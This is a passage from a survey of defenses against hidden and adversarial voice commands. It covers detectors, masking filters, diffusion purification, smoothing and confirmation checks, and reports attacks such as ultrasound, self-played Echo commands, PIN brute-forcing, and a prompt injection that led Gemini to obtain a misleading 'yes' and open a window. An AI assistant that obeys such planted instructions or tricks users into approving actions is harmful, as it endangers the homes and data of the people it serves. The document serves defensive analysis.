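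An attacker would need at most 30 dB of noise, and possibly less with a better search. With the limit of 500, the attack on mel inversion produced the target sentence from the unaltered recording in only 34% of attempts. Without the defense, the same method succeeded every time with a much smaller change, so the second goal probably made the search harder. The researchers ran the search for 5,000 steps and gave both goals equal weight throughout. They did not report whether a longer run or different weights would have helped, which is one of the checks Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

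The test favored the attacker in one respect. LPC uses random noise to rebuild the speech, and the team let the attacker know exactly which noise the defense would use. A real device could generate new noise for each command.

Louder attacks are easier to notice, but only if someone is in the room. Even then, a listener who hears a hiss may not realize that it contains a command. The stronger transformations also take longer. On a server processor, mel inversion took 0.57 seconds and LPC took 0.78 seconds, while engineers told Void's developers that they would usually reject a delay of 0.1 seconds. The recognizer must also transcribe every command twice, though it can do both at once if the device or server has enough computing power.

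### Adding noise to the recognizer's scores

Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, avoid most of this extra work by leaving the audio unchanged, so the recognizer's neural network has to run only once. At each moment in a recording, the network gives every possible character a score, called a logit. A second program, the decoder, turns the scores into text. The researchers add random noise to the scores before decoding and compare the resulting transcript with the normal one.

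The method works because the highest-scoring character tends to have a smaller lead in adversarial audio. In 50 attacks, the lead over the second-best character clustered around 4 to 6 points, while in 50 genuine recordings it varied more widely and was often larger. The noise added to each score had a standard deviation of 3, so the difference between two scores varies with a standard deviation of 3·√2, or about 4.2. This noise reverses the order of the top two characters about 12% of the time when the lead is 5 points, but only about 1% of the time when it is 10 points.

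In one example, the noise changed the transcript of a genuine recording from "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell", but changed part of an attack's transcript from "is advers" to "iesi hiayof vverse". The detector repeats the process with four sets of noise and rejects a recording if the average CER is above 60%.

Park and colleagues also tested sound played through a loudspeaker. They used an attack whose optimization simulates echoes and filtering, played 500 attacks and 500 genuine recordings in a small room, and recorded them with a Galaxy S8 from up to half a meter away. For comparison, they rebuilt three other detectors. One compares transcripts before and after filtering, and another does the same after adding simulated echoes and noise:

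| Detector | Files: false alarms | Files: misses | Loudspeaker: false alarms | Loudspeaker: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |
| Temporal dependency, first half | 1.2% | 14.2% | 5.4% | 58.8% |
| Added echoes | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| Noise on scores | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The filtering detector worked perfectly on Carlini and Wagner's files but was useless against the played attacks, because an attack that can survive a loudspeaker and a room can also survive a filter, even if its designers did not know about the detector. WaveGuard caught nearly all of the "room" attacks on Lingvo, so simulating echoes does not always let an attack evade detection. Still, the filtering detector's failure shows that testing such detectors only on files can be misleading.

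No one has published an adaptive test of the noise method. Park and colleagues expect that an attacker would need too much computing power to produce scores that resist the noise. The adaptive attack on DistriBlock gives some reason to doubt this, since it manipulated probabilities that recognizers calculate from these same scores. An attacker could similarly keep optimizing until the target characters scored far above the alternatives.

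### Training a classifier on known attacks

Another approach is to look for the perturbation directly. In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network on labeled examples of attacks and genuine speech. Such a classifier needs no transcript, so it can reject a recording before the recognizer runs.

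They used two collections, each half attacks and half genuine speech. One contained 900 attacks on DeepSpeech by Carlini and Wagner's method, and the other 1,800 attacks on single words by the genetic algorithm that Rajaratnam and colleagues had also used. These are the classifier's accuracy rates:

| Trained on | Tested on Carlini and Wagner | Tested on genetic |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.3% | 82.1% |
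| Genetic | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The classifier was excellent at detecting the attacks it was trained on, but sometimes no better than guessing against others. Part of the drop may come from the recordings, which were sentences in one collection and single words in the other. But the attacks also differ. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are quieter but have a regular pattern, while the genetic algorithm's look more like ordinary background noise.

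The target sentence mattered much less. A classifier trained on attacks with two of three target sentences was over 99% accurate on attacks with the third. This makes the method useful against someone who downloads a known attack tool and enters a new command. An attacker with a new method might evade the classifier without trying to. One who knew about the classifier could optimize the attack to evade it, but the researchers did not test this.

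### Newer recognizers and attacks

Several later tests used larger collections of recordings or newer recognizers. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested 1,800 sentences, many more than the WaveGuard team, but still used DeepSpeech. Their software adds a little noise to the recording, removes it with a diffusion model (a neural network that removes noise), and compares the transcripts from before and after. It caught 94 to 98% of attacks but also rejected 19 to 24% of genuine sentences, or four to five commands a day in a household that gives 20. The diffusion model distorted genuine speech enough to cause many transcription errors. Checking a sentence of six or seven seconds took 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

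Comparing transcripts worked better on the seven newer recognizers in the DistriBlock tests. Pizarro and colleagues removed frequencies above 7 kHz, applied noise reduction, and measured the character error rate (CER) between the new transcript and the original. Average detection accuracy was 90 to 97%, depending on which version of DistriBlock the attack had been built to evade, and 88 to 95% when the genuine speech was noisy. These attacks were loud, which probably made them easier for the filters to disrupt.

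Quieter attacks can also survive alteration. *WaveGuard* assumes that an attacker tunes the perturbation closely to one recognizer. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that hides commands in songs and optimizes them on four published recognizers in turn, so it cannot depend on the quirks of any one of them. All ten of its test commands worked on speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. After the researchers smoothed or resampled the audio, at least nine of the ten still worked on each service. A detector that used those alterations would often have found the same command in both transcripts. But the resampling, at 10,000 samples a second or more, was milder than WaveGuard's, and the researchers did not try mel inversion or LPC.

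*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer. The test used WaveGuard to clean the audio rather than to raise an alarm, but its word error rates (WER) still suggest how well comparing transcripts would detect attacks. Cleaning raised the WER for genuine speech only from 4.8% to 6.8%, so false alarms should be uncommon. For an older attack that silences Whisper, cleaning lowered the WER from 99.5% to 7.6%, a change that a detector should easily catch.

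Liao and colleagues' attack was more stable, with a WER of 75.4% before the transformation and 57.0% after. It changes the features that a speech model extracts from the recording, then turns them back into sound, rather than adding noise to the waveform. Ten volunteers heard no difference from the original in 86% of pairs. The recognizer got most words wrong before and after the transformation, but the two transcripts might still have differed enough to reveal the attack. This attack only garbles the transcript, and the researchers did not design it to evade WaveGuard.

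*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) proposes altering the recognizer instead of the audio. Modern recognizers can calculate with more or fewer digits, and changing the number hardly affects the transcription of genuine speech but can disrupt a finely tuned attack. The detector compares the transcripts produced at different precisions, and the recognizer doesn't need retraining. On Whisper, Liao and colleagues tried a related version that chooses a transcript by vote. The WER for their attack remained at 78.6%, so the vote did not recover the original words, but detection would require only that the transcripts differ.

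## Filtering out what people cannot hear (Dompteur)

A device can also filter every recording before the recognizer transcribes it, so it never has to decide whether a command is an attack. This avoids wrongly refusing commands, but it introduces errors in transcribing genuine speech.

Cleaning a recording can make an attack fail or force the attacker to make it audible. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) pursue the second goal in *DOMPTEUR*. They argue that no defense can stop every attacker who can change a recording without limit, because such an attacker could replace it with a spoken command. Their system, Dompteur, therefore removes the sounds people cannot hear, where many attackers hide their changes.

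### Hearing thresholds and masking

People hear a sound only if its level is above a threshold that depends on its frequency. A loud sound raises this threshold for nearby frequencies. It also hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterward. Both effects are called masking. Dompteur calculates the thresholds with a model of hearing from MPEG-1, the standard that defines the MP3 format.

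The software divides a recording into short frames and measures the strength S of each frequency in each frame. It keeps a frequency only if

S > H + Φ

where H is the hearing threshold at that moment and Φ is a safety margin in decibels. With Φ at 0, the filter removes only what people cannot hear. A higher Φ also removes faint sounds that they can. These invented values show the effect:

| Sound | Strength | Threshold | Φ = 0 | Φ = 12 |
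|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice at 1,000 Hz | 60 dB | 10 dB | kept | kept |
| Alteration at 1,100 Hz, masked by the voice | 35 dB | 42 dB | removed | removed |
| Alteration at 3,000 Hz | 20 dB | 12 dB | kept | removed |

A band-pass filter then removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.

The researchers also retrained the recognizer, Kaldi, on filtered speech. Without retraining, filtering raised its word error rate (WER) from 5.90% to 8.74%, which suggests that an ordinary recognizer relies partly on sounds people cannot hear. After retraining, the WER was 6.10% with Φ at 0 and 7.83% with Φ at 14, the latter about a third higher than the original system's. The filters add no noteworthy delay, but a manufacturer would have to retrain its recognizer.

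### How loud the adaptive attack became

Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the recognizer and the filters. The attack used 50 speech clips of about five seconds and tried to make the recognizer transcribe each as "send secret financial report". The team fed the results to the recognizer as files and kept the quietest successful version of each. In the table, a negative number means that the added noise had more energy than the speech:

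| Recognizer | Successful attacks | Speech level relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | |

The paper's main claim is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure comes from comparing the first row with Φ at 12, where only two attacks succeeded. The 27 successes with Φ at 9 give a more reliable estimate of about 16 dB.

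The attack's complete failure at Φ = 14 is also less conclusive than it looks. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, an attack with no limit on the noise should always succeed, so the search must have missed attacks that exist. One possible reason is that the search ignored every frequency the filter was currently removing, so it could not find attacks that would get through by making those frequencies louder. The Dompteur researchers acknowledge that attacks might succeed with other clips or better methods.

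Attacks were easier to hide in music than in speech. With Φ at 6, 45 of 50 attacks on music clips succeeded, and the noise was 16 dB below the music. The researchers say this figure overstates how well the noise was hidden, because music varies more in loudness than speech, and that the attacks sounded about as distorted as those on speech. With Φ at 12, only three succeeded.

The masking rule does more than the band-pass filter to make attacks louder. When the team used only a band-pass filter and narrowed it from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz, successful attacks fell from 18 to 11 out of 20, but the noise level hardly changed because the attacker moved the noise into the remaining band.

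### The listening test and what counts as success

The researchers recruited 355 listeners online to find out whether people notice the noise. Each listener rated the sound quality of two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. Every clip came in six versions: the original, a deliberately noisy copy, an attack on the original Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12. They chose the cleanest attacks available, which favored the attacker.

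The version people heard explained 69% to 82% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the type of sound. Whether they used headphones or loudspeakers made little difference. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people can clearly hear attacks on Dompteur. However, their main statistical test compared all six versions at once, including the deliberately noisy one, so it does not show by itself which attacks stood out. The listeners could also compare each attack with the original, which a person at home cannot do. They rated only quality, so the listening study did not measure whether they would suspect an attack.

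An audible attack can still make the assistant obey, but it has lost its main advantage over an ordinary recording of a spoken command. The attacker gains little by hiding a command in speech if the added noise has to be louder than that speech. A person may notice the suspicious sounds, and a liveness check may reject them because they come from a loudspeaker, though only the liveness check would help in an empty home.

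### Why the masking rules do not limit ultrasound

Dompteur assumes that people near the device hear what the microphone records. Ultrasound breaks this assumption because the microphone demodulates it into sound that exists only in the recording. If that sound is loud enough, the filter treats it as audible and keeps it. The same applies to an ordinary inaudible command.

VRIFLE uses ultrasound to change how a recognizer transcribes the owner's words, so an attacker can raise the volume in a way that would alert the owner if the sound were audible. Li and colleagues simulated the effect of this on commands they had not used to create the attack. One prepared sound turned 649 commands into "open the door" when they limited the added sound to 20% of the recording's full range, and 18,946 when they removed the limit.

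They did not test VRIFLE against Dompteur, but they tried simpler ways of cleaning the audio. The attack success rates below are for "open the door", and the last column gives the character error rate (CER) for genuine speech:

| Cleaning method | Naive attacker | Adaptive attacker | CER on genuine speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.49% | | 11.23% |
| Rounding samples to 8 bits | 97.96% | not tested | 13.43% |
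| Opus compression | 95.93% | not tested | 12.37% |
| Removing quiet segments | 99.49% | not tested | 23.58% |
| Band-pass, 50–4,000 Hz | 75.57% | 91.60% | 28.83% |
| Band-pass, 50–3,000 Hz | 12.47% | 78.88% | 41.06% |
| Resampling at 8,000 samples a second | 69.47% | 89.06% | 23.99% |
| Resampling at 6,400 samples a second | 19.34% | 81.42% | 35.04% |

Only the narrowest filter and the strongest resampling stopped most naive attacks. Their results are similar because audio with 6,400 samples a second cannot contain frequencies above 3,200 Hz. The adaptive attacker included the cleaning step in the optimization and regained most of the lost success, but the cleaning still damaged genuine speech. VRIFLE works mainly through low frequencies, which the owner's speech also needs. The researchers did not try a filter with a cutoff of 2,000 Hz or lower because the CER for genuine speech would have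 exceeded 45%.

Retraining might reduce the damage considerably. Li and colleagues report no retraining. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi with a 300–3,000 Hz filter and measured a WER of only 6.40%, though they used a different recognizer and clearer recordings of read sentences. But retraining to recognize low-frequency speech might not stop an attack that uses the same frequencies.

### Adding noise and removing it (AudioPure)

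A diffusion model can clean a recording without filtering out a fixed part of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, describe AudioPure, which adds random noise to cover the attacker's alterations and then uses the model to remove the noise in small steps. Because the model was trained on ordinary speech, it should rebuild the speech without the alterations.

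AudioPure uses three of the model's 200 noise steps. If x is the recording, on a scale from −1 to 1, and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy version is

√0.9994·x + √0.0006·z

The speech is almost unchanged, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. In the main tests, the attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the noise was typically about 12 times the largest allowed change. More steps would mask larger changes but also more of the speech. With ten steps, accuracy under a short version of the attack fell from 89% to 67%.

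The task was to recognize which of ten digits was spoken in a clip of about one second. AudioPure lowered accuracy on genuine clips from 100% to 97%. Under an adaptive attack, accuracy was 84% with AudioPure, about 1% with plain filters, and 71% with a recognizer trained on adversarial audio. When the researchers used five steps and let the attacker make larger changes, AudioPure's accuracy fell to 42% at a limit of 0.03 and 0% at 0.05. On a fast graphics card, AudioPure increased processing time from 0.10 to 1.02 seconds per clip.

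Full sentences proved harder. Kühne and colleagues tested the method on DeepSpeech against attacks that had succeeded 71 to 94% of the time. Two noise steps reduced their success rate to zero, though the attacks were naive. But the share of characters DeepSpeech recognized correctly in genuine speech fell from 78–86% to 65–67%. For the cleaned attacks, it was only 40–46%, so the cleaning blocked the attacker's sentence without recovering the original one.

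In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a diffusion model that cleans audio for speech recognition in several stages. They report lower character and word error rates than with earlier cleaning methods. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), this work extended diffusion-based cleaning from single words to longer speech.

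### Doubts from image recognition

AudioPure adapts DiffPure, a defense for image recognition, and later tests of DiffPure give reason to doubt the 84% figure. DiffPure's developers originally measured 70.64% accuracy under attack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). To save memory, they estimated the attack's gradients with a shortcut called the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned how researchers were testing such defenses and proposed stronger tests. *ADBM* (2024) describes attacks based on the adjoint method as flawed and reports only 42 to 49% accuracy for DiffPure in its own tests. *NADD* (2026) also warns that the method can make a defense look stronger than it is.

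Wu and colleagues used the adjoint method for AudioPure too. The error may be different for sound, but calculating the exact gradients should take much less memory for AudioPure than for DiffPure, because AudioPure has only three steps to reverse and DiffPure has dozens. Until someone calculates them, 84% is best read as an upper estimate.

A newer attack on images, DiffBreak, makes broad, smooth changes that are difficult for diffusion models to remove. *TARO* (2026) describes tests in which it reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion defenses to 0.0%. No one has reported anything comparable for AudioPure.

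The slow part of AudioPure, removing the added noise, may also contribute little. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested AudioPure on systems that check who is speaking and found that adding the noise without removing it gave nearly the same protection as the full process. They then trained a network to choose the noise for each recording, which takes about 14 milliseconds per second of audio. They tested this faster method against adaptive attackers, but not on speech recognition.

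### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it runs the recognizer on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, noisy copies of the attack look almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the vote should rarely differ. This allows a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result.

Wu and colleagues calculated such a guarantee for the digits, using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip, cleaned by the diffusion model. The guarantee covered changes with a total size of 0.25, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of 16,000 samples by 0.002 gives about this size. The system guaranteed the correct answer for 40% of digits, compared with the 84% it achieved in the attack tests with a different noise setting. Smoothing without the diffusion model,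 using a classifier trained on noisy speech, guaranteed 39%.

Voting on whole sentences is harder because 100 noisy copies typically produce 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, therefore vote on each word. Their software lines up the transcripts of 16 noisy copies in time and picks the most common word at each position. The recognizer can process the copies together, which limits the delay but takes more computing power. The voting becomes impractical with more than about 50 copies.

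The team tested two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. After they trained DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech, its WER on genuine recordings was 9% at the lower level and 12% at the higher one, compared with 9.7% for the original system. When they used a noise-reduction filter instead of this training, the WER was 14% and 26%, respectively.

An adaptive attacker could still make the trained system produce nearly all of the target sentence, but had to raise the added sound from 27 dB below the speech to 14 dB below at the lower noise level and 8 dB below at the higher one. Olivier and Raj consider added sound hard to notice when it is more than 20 to 25 dB below the speech. In practice, their defense has much the same effect as Dompteur, making the attack audible without preventing it.

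They also proved a guarantee for sentences. Suppose the transcript of a noisy recording has a WER below k, compared with some sentence, with a probability of at least p, where p is more than 50%. Then for any change smaller than

R = σ·z(p)

the WER remains below k more than half the time. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(p) comes from the normal distribution and equals 2.33 for a p of 99%.

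The guarantee covers only tiny changes. With σ at 0.02 and p at 99%, R is about 0.047, while the noise in a four-second clip of 64,000 samples has a total size of about 5.1, roughly 41 dB higher. Since the noise is 7 to 11 dB below the speech, the guarantee covers changes up to about 48 to 52 dB below the speech. Attacks on the unprotected recognizer were larger, averaging 27 dB below the speech. Estimating p would also take thousands of transcriptions per command. Even a transcript with few errors can be dangerous, since changing one word turns "lock the door" into "unlock the door".

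Ultrasound also removes the practical benefit of both noise-based methods, because an attacker can raise the volume without the owner hearing it. The ultrasonic attack VRIFLE succeeded up to 95.5% of the time on an unprotected recognizer when its sound was 5 dB louder than the owner's speech. Noise strong enough to mask that sound would also mask the speech.

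## Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions

Detectors and filters are meant to stop a hidden command before the assistant acts on it, but adaptive attackers often get past them. Confirmation limits the damage when that happens. If an assistant asks before it unlocks a door or spends money, an attacker who gets "unlock the front door" into the transcript still needs someone's approval. The assistant asks the same question whether the command arrived on ultrasound or in a song, so it does not have to detect the attack.

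### Notifications and audio challenges

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) considers several ways to involve the user. The simplest is a notification, in which the device beeps, vibrates or flashes a light when it accepts a command. This uses little power and hardly disturbs anyone. But the action still goes ahead, so the user has to notice the signal, understand it and undo the damage.

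An attacker would find it hard to hide a notification beep. A noise loud enough to drown it out could startle people, and canceling it with an opposite sound wave is nearly impossible, even in a calculation that made the attacker's task much simpler. The bigger problem is that people ignore warnings. Carlini and colleagues cite numerous studies showing this in other systems, and they expect most users to get used to voice command notifications too.

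A later study of Amazon Echo owners gives some support to this view. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) surveyed 18 owners and found that only 27% knew that a green light on the device means a call is in progress. The researchers also secretly connected a Bluetooth device to an Echo in each of three households while the residents were nearby. The Echo announced the connection aloud, and half of the residents worked out what had happened, but none suspected an attack.

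A spoken reply requires more attention from the user, but a fixed reply such as "yes" offers little protection because an attacker can disguise it in the same way as the command. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a reply that a person can easily give but an attacker cannot forge.

One candidate was the audio CAPTCHA, a recording of speech designed to be easy for people to understand but hard for computers. The researchers took 50 challenges from each of two systems then in use, cut them into segments and ran them through Google's speech recognizer. It perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the challenges from reCaptcha, Google's own system, and more than half of those from NLP Captcha. About 80% of the transcripts for each system had a CER of 30% or less, and reCaptcha accepted answers that were almost correct. Recognizers have improved greatly since 2016, so an audio puzzle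 that most people can solve is unlikely to stop a computer now.

To confirm a sensitive action, the assistant could ask the user to repeat five random digits. An attacker who could play sound into the room but not hear the digits would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing them. But an attacker who controlled a nearby phone could use its microphone to hear the digits and its speaker to repeat them.

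### What the assistants require

Commercial assistants mostly use simpler checks. Amazon's rules for Alexa depend on the action:

| Action by voice | Check | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Order a product | Four-digit code or recognized voice | User must turn the check on |
| Unlock a door | Spoken code every time | Unlocking is off |
| Disarm an alarm | Spoken code | Disarming by voice is off |
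| Unlock a connected car | PIN or one-time password | Developers must include the check |

The code for shopping is optional, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains. Users can also limit orders to household members whose voices Alexa recognizes. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this limit does not cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or payments through Amazon Pay. People who never shop by voice can disable voice purchasing by following the steps in Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*.

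Locks have a stricter default. Alexa cannot unlock a device until someone enables unlocking in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's developer documentation (last updated on September 30, 2026). Users who enable unlocking by voice must also set a four-digit PIN, according to the lock maker Schlage (2023). They must speak the PIN every time, according to Amazon's announcement of the feature in Japan.

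The rule for alarms comes from Amazon's *Alexa, Arm My Security System* (2018), which also lets customers use either their existing alarm PIN or a separate code for Alexa. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* lets developers use a PIN managed by the carmaker if it has at least four digits.

Google (2025) describes a system in which its assistant Gemini asks the user to confirm certain actions, depending on the context. According to Schlage's setup instructions for Alexa and Google Assistant, most smart home systems require a PIN to unlock a door by voice.

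A phone can use its screen lock instead. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) reported in *Light Commands* that the Siri and Alexa apps required users to unlock their phones before opening a front door or disabling an alarm. Apple may have changed its rules since then.

Protection for one action does not always extend to similar ones. Sugawara and colleagues found that "open the garage door" often needed no PIN, even though "unlock front door" did. A year later, *Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services* (2021) described Alexa and Google Home as offering but not enforcing a second check for sensitive functions. Amazon now requires developers to include such a check for cars.

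### A speaker that answered its own questions

Esposito and colleagues showed that a spoken "yes" gives little protection, because an Echo would carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could play them by briefly pairing a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth, or by getting the owner to open a malicious Alexa app that streamed a radio station. The commands were ordinary synthetic speech, so people in the same room could hear them.

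When Alexa asked for confirmation, the attacker only needed to play a "yes" about six seconds after the command. These are the results from the team's tests on its own accounts:

| Action | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off lights | Sometimes | 14 of 15 |
| Call a phone number | Yes | 11 of 15 |
| Buy a product | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Change a calendar | Sometimes | 8 of 9 |

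The calls failed because Alexa misheard the number, not because of the confirmation. Alexa also misunderstood the name of one product, but the researchers could still buy the item it put in the cart instead.

The tests were small, and they used a second flaw that kept the Echo from lowering the volume of the attacker's audio. Still, they show that requiring a fixed answer is weak protection, because the attacker knew what to say and when without hearing Alexa's question. Someone using ultrasound could presumably send the "yes" the same way as the command, so the owner would hear only Alexa.

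The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. According to Esposito (2023) in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, Amazon made changes between December 2021 and January 2022. These changes blocked the radio method and a trick that used long silences to keep a malicious app running. Esposito describes the fixes as partial. Amazon confirmed to Threatpost that it had fixed the problem with silences and said it monitors published apps for malicious behavior.

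These changes made it harder for an attacker to play audio through the speaker. Neither account mentions a change to the spoken "yes" or to the Bluetooth method.

### Guessing, overhearing and stealing a PIN

Asking for a PIN is more secure than asking for a "yes" because an attacker has to know the PIN. In 2020, Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to open a phone app. An attacker with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance of success.

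That protection disappears if the device allows unlimited guesses. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of each connected device. One popular lock, the August Smart Lock Pro, accepted PINs as short as one digit and did not limit wrong attempts. The team wrote a program that spoke one PIN after another to a Google Home. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take

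10,000 × 13 seconds ≈ 36 hours

The program eventually unlocked the door. A family away for a weekend might not have noticed. The lock's maker may have added a limit since then.

An attacker may be able to overhear a PIN instead of guessing it, because users have to say it aloud. Sugawara and colleagues add that people often reuse PINs, and that protecting more commands with the same PIN creates more chances to overhear it. A one-time password avoids this problem because an overheard password will not work again.

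A malicious app could also trick the user into revealing a PIN. Esposito and colleagues built an app that imitated Alexa, passing users' questions to it and repeating its answers. All the participants in the three households noticed slow or incorrect replies, but they blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device. The app captured all 41 commands. The researchers did not have the app request a PIN, but people who believed they were talking to Alexa might well have given one.

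Voice recognition is no more secure. Sugawara and colleagues trained three phones and a tablet to recognize a woman's voice, then tried wake words from a text-to-speech service with 18 English voices. They found a synthetic voice that each device accepted as hers. Amazon's voice check for purchases is a different system, but an attacker could try the same approach against it or use a recording of the owner.

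### A "yes" to a question the user did not hear

Besides forging the user's answer, an attacker can defeat a confirmation by getting a genuine "yes" from the user and applying it to a different question. The security company SafeBreach found a way to do this on Google's Gemini and describes it in *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on June 3, 2026.

The attacker sent the victim a message containing hidden instructions for Gemini. When the victim asked Gemini to read out new notifications, it processed the message and followed the instructions. Google already had a safeguard against such attacks, and every attempt to make an unrelated "yes" or "thanks" trigger an action failed. But when Gemini first asked whether to open a window, a "yes" from the user opened it. The researchers concluded that the safeguard probably checked whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last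 output.

That output could include text that the user did not hear. Gemini did not read link text aloud, so the attacker could make it put the question about the window in a link while asking aloud whether the user was still there. A driver who was not looking at the screen would naturally answer "yes", and Gemini would open the window at home. In another version, Gemini asked about the window aloud in a language the user did not understand, then asked a harmless question in English.

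The researchers used the same method to save false information in Gemini's long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. They demonstrated the attacks on video but did not report success rates.

No check of the speaker would have prevented this, because the "yes" came from the owner. Voice matching, a liveness check and a presence check such as VAuth should all accept it.

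SafeBreach told Google about the problem on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for malicious instructions, had stopped the attacks. This fix improves detection before the confirmation step. If the confirmation still works as SafeBreach inferred, an attacker whose instructions got past the classifier might be able to exploit the confirmation again. Instructions hidden in sound might exploit confirmations the same way in an assistant built on an audio-language model.

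### What makes a confirmation useful

The Echo accepted the attacker's answer, and Gemini accepted an answer from a user who did not know what was being asked. A useful confirmation must therefore come through a channel the attacker cannot use, and the user must know what they are approving.

A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Let m be the chance that a command gets past all the other defenses, and q the chance that the attacker can then supply the confirmation. If the attacker cannot supply it, let u be the chance that the user approves the command by mistake. The chance that the attack succeeds is

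m·(q + (1 − q)·u)

If an adaptive attacker can evade every detector, only the confirmation step can stop the attack. An attacker can nearly always fake a spoken "yes", so the attack nearly always succeeds, however careful the user is. With a secret, random four-digit PIN and three guesses, the attacker's chance of faking the confirmation is only 0.0003. But even if the attacker could never fake it, the user might still approve the request. If users approve one in ten unexpected requests, one attack in ten succeeds.

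The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Can the attacker supply it? | Does the user know what they are approving? |
|---|---|---|
| Beep or light | The device does not wait for an answer | Only if they notice and understand the signal |
| Spoken "yes" | Yes | Only if they hear and understand the question |
| Recognized voice | Yes, with a recording or a similar voice | Not necessarily |
| Spoken PIN | Yes, after guessing, overhearing or stealing it | Only if they hear and understand the question |
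| Random spoken challenge | Yes, if the attacker can hear it | Only if it names the action |
| Unlocked phone | Not by sound, but the phone may already be unlocked | Not necessarily |
| Button on a phone screen | Not by sound alone | Yes, if they read an accurate description |

Unlocking a phone shows that the owner is there, but not that they want a particular action. If someone is already using the phone, it might carry out an inaudible command without further approval.

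A button beside a description of the action comes closest to meeting both conditions. *Open, Sesame!* proposes a version of this in which users confirm sensitive requests in an app's dialogue box. The attacker would then need to control the app or phone as well as the assistant's microphone. A button also protects the user's answer from attacks like VRIFLE, which changes how a recognizer transcribes the owner's speech and might be able to turn a spoken "no" into a "yes".

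The button has to describe the action clearly, since a user who sees only "Confirm?" may assume it refers to something they just asked for. On-screen confirmation is also less convenient. Carlini and colleagues point out that it reduces the value of a voice interface, and some people use voice control because they cannot easily use a touchscreen.

The differences matter most when the user cannot hear the assistant. Sugawara and colleagues found that an attacker could first tell the device to lower its volume, which made some devices silent and others barely audible. The owner might still see an indicator light, but would probably not hear the assistant ask for a "yes" or reject a long series of wrong PINs. Muting the assistant does not help the attacker if the user must press a button to confirm the action.

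Manufacturers could make spoken confirmation safer by playing sensitive questions at or above a set volume and refusing the action if the device cannot play them. This would not have stopped the attack on Gemini, where the user heard one question while the safeguard relied on another. SafeBreach recommends tracking everything that passes between the assistant and the user, including output that the user does not notice. An assistant could apply this by accepting a "yes" only as an answer to the last question it spoke aloud. Conventional software, rather than the language model, should write that question in the user's chosen language, because hidden instructions can influence the model's output.

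### The burden on users

Frequent confirmations are inconvenient and may teach people to approve requests without thinking. If a household gives 20 commands a day and two are sensitive, it will answer about 730 confirmation requests a year if the assistant asks only about sensitive commands, or 7,300 if it asks about every command. Almost all of these requests will follow the household's own commands, so its members will rarely have a reason to say no.

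There seems to be little direct research on how quickly this happens with voice assistants. Carlini and colleagues cite studies of warnings in other systems, and the households in the Echo experiments had only six participants in total. Neither paper measured how often people approve a voice assistant's request without paying attention, so there is no reliable value for u.

Each attempt in the test of the August lock took 13 seconds, which gives a rough idea of how long a spoken PIN takes. That delay may be acceptable for unlocking a door once a day, but not for turning on a light.

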